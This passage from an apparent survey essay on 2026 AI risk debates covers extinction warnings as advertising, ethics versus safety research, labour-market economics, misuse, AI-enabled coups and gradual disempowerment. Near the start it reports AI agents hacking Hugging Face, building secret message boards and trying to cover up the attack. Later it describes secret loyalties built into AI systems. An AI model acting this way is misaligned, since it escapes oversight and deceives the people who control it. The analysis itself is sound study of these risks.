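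Campaigners who want such laws may do better by talking about present harms anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argued that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the uproar over Coxon's post, though it's too early to say how long the public's interest will last.

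Some critics are more concerned about blame than attention. Ball objects to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they hacked Hugging Face. He cites Melanie Mitchell, who points out that safeguards against hacking were off, the engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and staff could have shut the agents down if they had been paying attention. The Contrarian borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which people pass responsibility along until nobody holds it. It argues that when everyone discusses what AI might decide to do, they talk less about what its makers are choosing to do.

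This is a fair complaint about the language, but a company's carelessness doesn't make its agents harmless. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which calls for aggressive regulation, reports that some 1,200 agents built secret message boards, where they planned the attack and then attempts to cover it up. The law can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite even though the dog did the biting. It could hold OpenAI liable in the same way, without first settling how independent the agents were.

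### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some people who call the warnings advertising mean that the warnings are intended as advertising. Marx says in the full title of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the companies want to fill their pockets. Bender and Hanna, quoted by Religion News Service, are more careful. They accept that some signatories of public statements about extinction are genuinely concerned, but say that for others it is "a running of the con".

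Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were both acting in good faith. Marcus also believes that people inside the companies mean what they say, and he finds it terrifying that so many of them have found reasons to keep building something they consider so dangerous. If he is right, the companies are more to blame than if the warnings were a sales trick.

Others argue that the warnings help the companies whether or not anyone intends it. Ball suggests that a technology able to wipe out civilisation must sound very powerful to a buyer. Marcus says that whenever "doomers" scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists invest billions more, and that a decade of this has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which also gave investors a reason to invest.

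Big Technology replies that if the warnings of September 2026 were marketing, they failed badly. Politicians used them to call for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare their stock market listings.

Which effect is larger depends on how likely a halt is. Suppose a warning persuades investors that a company's future profits will be larger by a fraction g, but also creates a probability q that a government stops the work and the profits never come. The warning raises the company's value only if

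(1 + g)(1 − q) > 1, or g > q / (1 − q)

If a warning about AI creates a 10% chance of a halt to development, investors must raise their profit forecasts by more than 11% to make up for it. In May 2023, when the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, a halt was unlikely, so companies risked little by making their AI sound powerful. By September 2026 a halt was less unlikely, so the claim that such warnings are advertising is more believable about 2023 than about 2026.

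The Contrarian suggests that even a slowdown might benefit some companies by giving them more time to make profits before they list their shares. That may be true, but if a boom and a slowdown both count as evidence that the warnings are profitable, it's hard to see what evidence could count against that claim.

Late in September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported on a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares. It included a warning about "existential risks to humanity", according to the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Companies list dangers in a prospectus largely to protect themselves from investors who might later sue, so it is an unusual place to advertise. But lawyers also include remote risks, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic sincerely believes it.

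An employee's interests can also differ from the company's. Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though it adds that this doesn't make their warnings false.

### Where AI ethics and AI safety agree and conflict

Researchers on present harms usually call their field AI ethics, while those who work on extinction call theirs AI safety. Their disagreement became conspicuous in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but ethics researchers complained that it focused on speculative risks and ignored the harm the industry was already doing to people.

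AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. If the fields were the same size and researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50%.

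Researchers in the two fields have more subjects in common than personal ties. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found several research problems that both fields share. Bristow and colleagues say both fields blame competition between companies and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. For example, a law that let outside inspectors examine AI systems could help expose a biased hiring program or a badly sealed test environment. Bristow and colleagues also object to the labels. Calling discrimination a "short-term" problem suggests that it will soon go away, and keeping the word "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest is not a safety matter for the person arrested.

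The fields do disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control permanently. Bristow and colleagues trace many of their other disagreements to this one, including those about urgency, money and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Anyone who thinks the chance is negligible will resent almost any money spent on reducing it.

Some ethics researchers also distrust the ideas behind AI safety. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that they connect with the pursuit of AGI, including effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that she was interested in how eugenics influenced that pursuit. Critics of the acronym say it lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing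 a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe. The second point seems right, although the history may help explain which dangers wealthy donors notice.

The conflict is sharpest in politics. Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat. Sanders has attacked corporate power throughout his career, so he shows that one person can hold both concerns. In the November elections, American voters rejected data centres. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, accused top Democrats of responding by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters.

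Gebru objects to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security, and the two approaches would conflict even if everyone acted in good faith. People who fear that a model could help someone make a plague have good reason to limit the details of its tests to a few officials and company staff. Gebru wants citizens to help decide which AI systems get built and who is responsible for them, which is hard if the relevant facts are secret.

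## Economic upheaval as the main danger

People who see economic upheaval as the main danger think AI's gravest likely effect is on jobs, incomes and workers' bargaining power. They are more worried about AI that works well than about AI that works badly, such as a program that wrongly refuses someone a loan. Better alignment would not reassure them, because an AI that reliably follows instructions can replace a worker at least as easily as one that doesn't.

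People who see economic upheaval as the main danger disagree widely about how much will change. Some expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in a decade, while others expect human labour to lose most of its value. Both expectations can lead to the same worry because workers can lose heavily even when the economy gains very little. If a firm pays someone $100 for a task and a machine can do it for $95, the firm saves only $5 by switching. The worker loses the whole $100, and $95 of it goes to whoever supplies the machine.

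### Acemoglu's small gain

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, the model behind the estimate is complicated but comes down to one multiplication:

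productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

For the share of tasks, Acemoglu combined two studies. One found that about 20% of American job tasks were exposed to AI, and the other that firms could profitably automate about 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Together these give 4.6%. For the saving, he averaged two experiments, one in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and another in which it made customer support staff 14% more productive. The average is 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 15.4%, and

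0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

That is a gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered it to less than 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that he would find 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, which is ten times as much. Acemoglu's forecast for total output is a little higher, at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

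All three inputs are now out of date. The 20% came from ratings of what 2023 language models could do. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one task, whereas millions of users share the cost of a general language model. The two experiments studied people working with chatbots, but by 2026 AI agents were completing many tasks on their own.

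Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used the same framework with more recent studies and still estimated a gain of only about 1.5% by 2035. Even if firms could profitably automate every task in Acemoglu's 20%, the gain would be only 3.1%. For a gain of 25%, AI would have to halve the cost of half the work in the economy.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues, more seriously, that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could change it, such as by speeding up science. The paper's formula works for savings on existing tasks, but it can't rule out a boom from another source. Acemoglu also expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, so workers have reason to worry even if the gains are as small as he forecasts.

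### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the opposite extreme, in which machines learn to do everything people do. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking.

The model assumes that the tasks depend on one another. A restaurant with tireless robot cooks can't serve more dinners than its waiters can carry, so the waiters become more valuable as the kitchen speeds up. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, output is

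output = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital (including computers), L is labour and A is general productivity. The formula holds as long as labour is scarce compared with capital. When machines can do everything, output is simply A × (K + L), so a worker adds no more than one extra unit of machinery would. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks, and workers receive 66% of all income. The table shows what the model implies for output and wages, with both set to 100 at the start.

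| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Starting level | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | Starting level | 119 | 83 |
| 70% | Doubled | 163 | 156 |
| 100% | Doubled | 239 | 36 |

If machines can do more tasks but there are no more machines than before, workers crowd into the remaining tasks and their wage falls. If capital also doubles, human work limits production and workers earn far more. Once no task needs a person, human work no longer limits production. The wage falls to 36 and would stay there however much capital the economy added.

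Whether wages rise therefore depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines learn to do 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. In the second, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. In the third, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, machines quickly learn many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, so wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year.

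These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. Small changes to the model also greatly affect the results. If a tenth of income goes to resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the gentle first scenario. If machines also speed up research, everyone's income rises, including workers'. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that economic policy has to be able to change course because the scenarios differ so widely.

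### Forecasts of mass unemployment

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of whether AI was already hurting young workers, cites his warning. His forecast is useful because it specifies which workers would be affected, how many and by when.

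*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026), by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, describes a worse outcome. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and the firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. Companies have laid off office workers and used part of the savings to buy more AI. One company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget has quadrupled although its total spending has fallen.

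The laid-off workers then spend less, and the companies that used to sell to them protect their profits by replacing more people. Spending falls sharply because the lost jobs are well paid. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so the memo estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Output still grows on paper, but the money doesn't reach households, which the memo calls "Ghost GDP".

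The memo seems to have contributed to a real fall in share prices that week, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). In *AI #157*, the blogger thezvi found many of the memo's details good but thought that with AI this capable "we probably all die", which would matter more to investors than their shares.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The firm argues that higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, and that people spend or invest those profits. For demand to collapse as Citrini imagines, income from work would have to vanish while the owners of capital left their money idle.

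Citadel is right that every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income. Demand could still fall short for a while if the owners saved much more than workers had, but in Citrini's own story companies are investing huge sums in data centres, which also adds to demand. Citadel is much less convincing on whether the money would reach the people who had lost their jobs, because companies could sell everything they make and still have little work for a former product manager.

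Citrini's memo had American job openings falling below 5.5 million in October 2026, but there were 7.52 million in September, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is evidence against the memo's timing, though not against something similar happening later.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on American jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated their study in August 2026 with records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They tracked a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths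 and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in exposed jobs were therefore short of where they would have been, had they kept pace with their peers, by

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

A year earlier the gap had been 15%. The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. There was also no sign of mass displacement, since total employment at these firms grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

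Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points less after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' job prospects, or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect.

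IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that Goldman Sachs studied over 800 occupations in rich countries and found that exposure to AI was associated with slower job growth. The slowdown was more than three times as large for entry-level workers as for workers overall. Employment in American call centres was 39% below its earlier trend. In South Korea, the number of workers aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 in four years, and 94% of that loss was in highly exposed industries. The Korean figure would be weaker evidence of AI's effect if most young Koreans already worked in those industries or if there were fewer young Koreans overall.

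In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect on unemployment in the US government's household survey up to August 2026 and found none. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points.

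Two other analyses, reported in Swedish in Realtid's *Unga slås ut på arbetsmarknaden*, also suggest causes other than AI. Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag found that young people without degrees had fared even worse than graduates. Official unemployment figures did not show this because many had stopped looking for work. Ernie Tedeschi found that since June 2023 unemployment had risen most among young people in jobs with little exposure to AI, such as building work and personal training.

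These results conflict less than they seem. The payroll study counts jobs in particular occupations, while the household survey counts people without any job. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager lowers the payroll count without raising unemployment. If AI is closing some of the usual routes into office work, the people who wanted those careers suffer a real loss, even if nearly all of them find other work. A survey can also miss a modest effect, so a result that is "not significant" doesn't show that there was no effect.

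AI can also hurt young workers without automating their jobs. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to employers' growing demand for AI skills. A general shortage of openings mattered more. The researchers had data on the skills employers asked for but not on whether firms were automating work.

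None of this is close to the pace Amodei described. If employment of young workers in exposed jobs kept falling by 11% every 43 months, it would take about 21 years to halve, not the five years Amodei allowed. The fall could speed up as AI improves, and the gap with less exposed jobs has been widening. But losing half of these jobs by 2030 would require a sharp acceleration that hadn't appeared in payroll data by June 2026.

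### Productivity and labour's share of income

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale while output kept growing, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) notes is the same as the average since 1947. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so productivity growth slowed while AI was spreading. Swings of this size would hide all of Acemoglu's 0.07% a year and might hide much of Cowen's 0.71 points.

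The share of output that goes to workers has changed more. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. From the end of World War II to 2000 it was mostly between 62% and 65%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026). It had already fallen to 55.3% by early 2025, so at least three quarters of the decline came before then. Economists have attributed the long decline to cheaper computers, global trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

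A different measure gives a similar result. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, down from about 58% in 1970, while domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. AI may have contributed to this without replacing anyone, because when companies pay Nvidia far more for a chip than it costs to make, profits rise and labour's share of income falls. Workers' share was already shrinking before any mass automation, which makes it harder to assume that they will share fully in the gains if it comes.

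### Whether earlier technologies are a guide

Citadel's optimism is based mainly on history. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week by the twenty-first century. He was right about productivity, but people found new things to want and made a living by providing them. Citrini accepts that for two centuries new technology created more jobs than it destroyed. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for another twenty years.

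Citrini answers that all those new jobs needed a human to do them. When machines took over some work, people could move to other jobs because they could learn almost anything and the machines couldn't. An AI that keeps improving at the jobs people would move to removes that advantage.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing good instructions for AI, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before AI. A new job protects workers only if it includes something machines can't do, or can't do cheaply. Counting new jobs is therefore a poor test of whether the old pattern still holds. It would be better to look at what people in those jobs do and whether AI is learning to do it.

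Citadel also argues that computing is scarce. Replacing office workers on a large scale would require vastly more of it, which would raise its price, and firms would keep their workers if AI became more expensive than they are. This would slow automation, but the price of AI would also limit pay. If an AI agent can do a job for $20,000 a year, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, and that limit falls whenever computing gets cheaper.

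Some work may remain human because people prefer it that way. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages in their model can keep rising even after machines can do everything. Nobody knows how many such jobs there would be, or how much people would pay for a human when a machine was as good and far cheaper.

History is good evidence about what happens while machines can do only part of the work. The American economy was still at that stage in 2026, and people who see AI as a normal technology expect it to stay there for decades. But no past technology could do everything people do, so history can't show what would happen if one could.

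Even the reassuring part of the record includes long and painful periods. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. Wages recovered two generations later, too late to help workers who had lost their trades in middle age. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period of stagnation the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described it. Allen believes that Britain and the United States have been in another since the early 1970s.

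### Who owns the gains

For people who hold this view, the problem is distribution. Korinek and Suh's model shows why, though it simplifies distribution by treating the economy as a single typical household that owns all the capital. That household gets much richer even as its wages collapse. In reality, many people own little beyond a home and a pension, so they would have only their collapsing wages.

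In the last row of the table, workers' pay has fallen from 100 to 36, although the economy produces more than twice as much. A tax of about 20% on income from capital would restore their old pay and still leave the owners with far more than before. But the tax might discourage the investment that produced the gains, and owners could move their capital abroad.

Governments would also have to find new sources of money. The US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings, so its income would shrink just as more people needed help. In Citrini's memo, politicians argue about a tax on AI computing and about a public fund that would own a share of AI's profits and pay households a dividend.

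Unemployment benefits support people until they find similar work, usually within months, but in the gentlest of Korinek and Suh's scenarios with a wage collapse, pay doesn't start to recover until about the ninth year. Many American mortgages last thirty years, and lenders assume the borrower will keep earning. Slowing automation down could give workers higher wages and more time to adjust, but in the model the economy also gives up a growing share of its potential output.

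People without wages would depend on others choosing to share with them. Even in 2026, when jobs were plentiful, Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute thought workers' share of income was falling mainly because they "just don't have leverage to bid up their wages" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP*, 2026). Workers can at least threaten to strike, but the threat wouldn't work if nobody needed their labour, and they might then lose political power as well as pay.

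## Misuse, concentrated power and gradual loss of human influence

Workers who can't threaten to strike have lost one way to make the people in charge listen. Some researchers think that if nearly everyone lost influence this way, it could amount to an existential catastrophe, even without a machine rebellion. Others worry about a terrorist or would-be dictator using obedient AI.

In misuse, someone uses AI to attack other people. In concentrated power, a government or firm uses AI to replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation it used to need. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over so many tasks and decisions to AI that their institutions stop serving them, which can happen without anyone attacking others or seizing power. An AI that reliably did what its user wanted would make attacks and coups easier, so people who worry about these dangers don't expect alignment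 alone to keep anyone safe.

### Misuse

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives governments a shared assessment of these dangers. Over 100 experts worked on it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). They found that general-purpose AI can write laboratory instructions, help work out why an experiment failed and answer technical questions, all of which could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But they were very unsure how much this raises the real risk, because producing such weapons is also hard in practice, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains. In 2025 several companies added safeguards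 to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice, which was a sensible precaution but doesn't show that a novice would have succeeded.

Cyberattacks are less in doubt, since AI companies have caught criminals and government-linked groups using their tools in real attacks. But defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws in their own software, so a rule that stops attackers may also slow repairs. Biology has the same problem. According to Gulf News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research on making the chikungunya virus more harmful, and acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines.

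Gulf News also describes a 2025 RAND study which concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. The researchers warned that this could change if governments made AI part of the chain of decisions, or if an AI got into these systems without permission.

Access matters because very few people want to kill on a huge scale. Suppose that anyone able to make a dangerous pathogen has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to use one in a given year. If n people have the ability and they decide independently, then

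P(at least one attempt in a year) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

With 1,000 such people, the chance of an attempt is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is practically certain. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI could greatly increase the danger without making anyone more malicious or the best experts more skilled.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what else must happen for an attempted attack to cause extinction: the attack must do real damage, the damage must spread very widely, and every effort to stop it must fail. Even then, some people might survive and adapt, because people live far apart and in very different conditions. Misuse is therefore a more convincing account of how AI could help kill millions than of how it could help kill everyone. Defenders also have several chances to stop an attack, such as by screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early or developing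 vaccines faster, though an attacker may look for another route.

### Concentrated power

Restricting access to AI protects people from malicious outsiders, but not from those who still have access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

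*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently rely on other people to stay in power. If a president orders the army to fire on a crowd, the soldiers can refuse, and civil servants can delay an illegal order or leak it to a newspaper. A ruler who could give all this work to AI would no longer need their cooperation.

Davidson and his co-writers describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that looks like an ordinary product, and an army that buys it might not discover whom it obeys until too late. Or a few people could get sole use of AI that beats the top human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, before anyone else has a comparable system. Better alignment might not help in any of these cases, since a system with a secret loyalty,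 for example, is already well aligned with the person who put the loyalty there.

The argument assumes that AI will surpass top experts in the skills a coup requires, and people who see AI as a normal technology may doubt that this will happen soon. Machines also need fuel, parts and repairs, so for some time a plotter who no longer needed soldiers might still depend on technicians and suppliers, who could also refuse to help.

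Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and to share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Sharing advanced systems conflicts with the usual advice on misuse, which is to limit how many people have access to dangerous abilities. A reasonable compromise would be to give courts, legislatures and rival agencies access to systems that are too dangerous to release to the public. A dozen institutions that watch one another are much harder to subvert than one, and giving them access creates far fewer potential attackers than a public release would.

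### Gradual disempowerment

Most people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that everyone could eventually lose it, including the people at the top. Their argument does not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or AI systems that conspire to take over.

The argument about gradual loss of human influence starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Some are explicit, such as votes and customers' choices. Others arise because institutions need people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and one that needs recruits can't mistreat their families too badly. Nobody had to design these incentives, and they work to some extent even where people can't vote.

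In the gradual scenario, AI becomes a cheaper or better choice than people for one role after another, including making decisions, producing art and keeping people company. A firm that keeps its human managers may lose to one that doesn't, so each firm has a good reason to switch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of many such handovers, most of them small and often rational. Humanity has no central authority that could weigh them all and decide whether to go ahead.

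As institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. Explicit controls, such as voting, weaken as well. Politicians may ask an AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says, while voters rely on AI to tell them what the politicians did. Everyone can still vote, but fewer understand what they are voting on. If an institution already rewards something harmful, as when a media company profits from compulsive viewing, AI may pursue it more effectively than people did.

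In the past, a society whose culture became very harmful to its own members lost workers and soldiers, and so tended to fall behind other societies. If machines do the work and the fighting, such a society could prosper while its people did badly.

Losses in one system then cause losses in others. Companies that earn money without workers may come to pay most of the taxes, so the government listens to them and makes it easier to replace people. AI-made news and entertainment presents this as normal, so voters demand less, and companies replace more people. Suppose that people lose d points of economic influence, that each point lost costs them a points of political influence, and that each point of political influence lost costs them another b points of economic influence. If the rounds get smaller, then

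total economic loss = d / (1 − ab)

With d at 10, and a and b both at 0.6, the total loss is about 15.6 points. If ab reaches 1, each round of loss is as large as the one before, and the loss continues until people have no influence left. Such a spiral is possible, but this argument doesn't establish that the world is in one, because nobody has measured a or b and there is no agreed unit of influence.

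People can depend on AI without catastrophe, just as they depend on electricity but can still replace the company that supplies it. The loss of influence becomes existential only if people have no realistic way to regain it. The loss also need not be slow. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" is relative to the standard story of a sudden takeover.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

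A society could also weaken gradually and then collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk accumulative if smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse", and decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into two rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. A society in better shape might have repaired its power grids and recovered, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes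 official announcements. Errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could end with a thriving economy that does nothing for people. If Kasirzadeh is right, the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety seems partly mistaken, because surveillance and misinformation would be among the causes of an existential catastrophe.

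Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing Covid-19's worldwide spread and disruption of supply chains. The pandemic does show how far a shock can travel, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down many banks at once. For decisive risks, she suggests something closer to the central controls on nuclear weapons.

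### Whether people would correct course

Slow changes give people time to react. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses a common objection to fears of superintelligence, that humanity would pass several checkpoints at which it could still stop the danger. This objection seems even stronger when the danger takes years to develop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument by Kulveit and his co-authors, adds that once the problem begins, people will understand it better, have powerful AI to help them, and all want to solve it if they are all losing power. It suggests leaving most of the work until then.

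Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes things worse, and treat people almost as onlookers. Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites smashed power looms in the 1810s, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on the use of AI after their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely. In the formula above, a would be negative if losing economic influence made people fight harder in politics. With a at −0.6, the total loss would be about 7.4 points, less than the original 10.

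One reply, from *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority. A commander might check an AI's recommendations a little less carefully each year, without ever deciding to stop checking. Researchers would need to find out where AI stops helping people decide and starts deciding for them, and when the change becomes hard to reverse.

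Another reply is that people expect some other institution to protect them. Those who study the economy may count on the state to regulate it, and those who study the state may count on culture to constrain it. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* calls this a shell game, because the economy, the state and culture all come to depend less on people at the same time.

People who notice what is happening to them also need some leverage. The screenwriters could hurt the studios by stopping work because the studios still needed scripts. The Luddites understood what the looms were doing to them, but Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of their revolt was often short-lived. His history is good evidence that people will resist, but their success may depend on resisting while somebody still needs them.

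### Whether aligned AI would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI would remove most of the danger. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. AI might produce most films and books, but people would still choose which to pay for. Anyone in charge of a country or a leading AI company could ask a truthful assistant whether they were about to lose control. Only a few dozen people hold such positions, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so they should be able to agree on limits.

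The notes estimate that a catastrophe in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a strong argument that the people at the top would keep control. As the notes acknowledge, it is much less reassuring for everyone else, because only a small fraction of people own enough capital to matter. People with no savings and no effective vote may not care much whether a few humans or AI systems are in charge.

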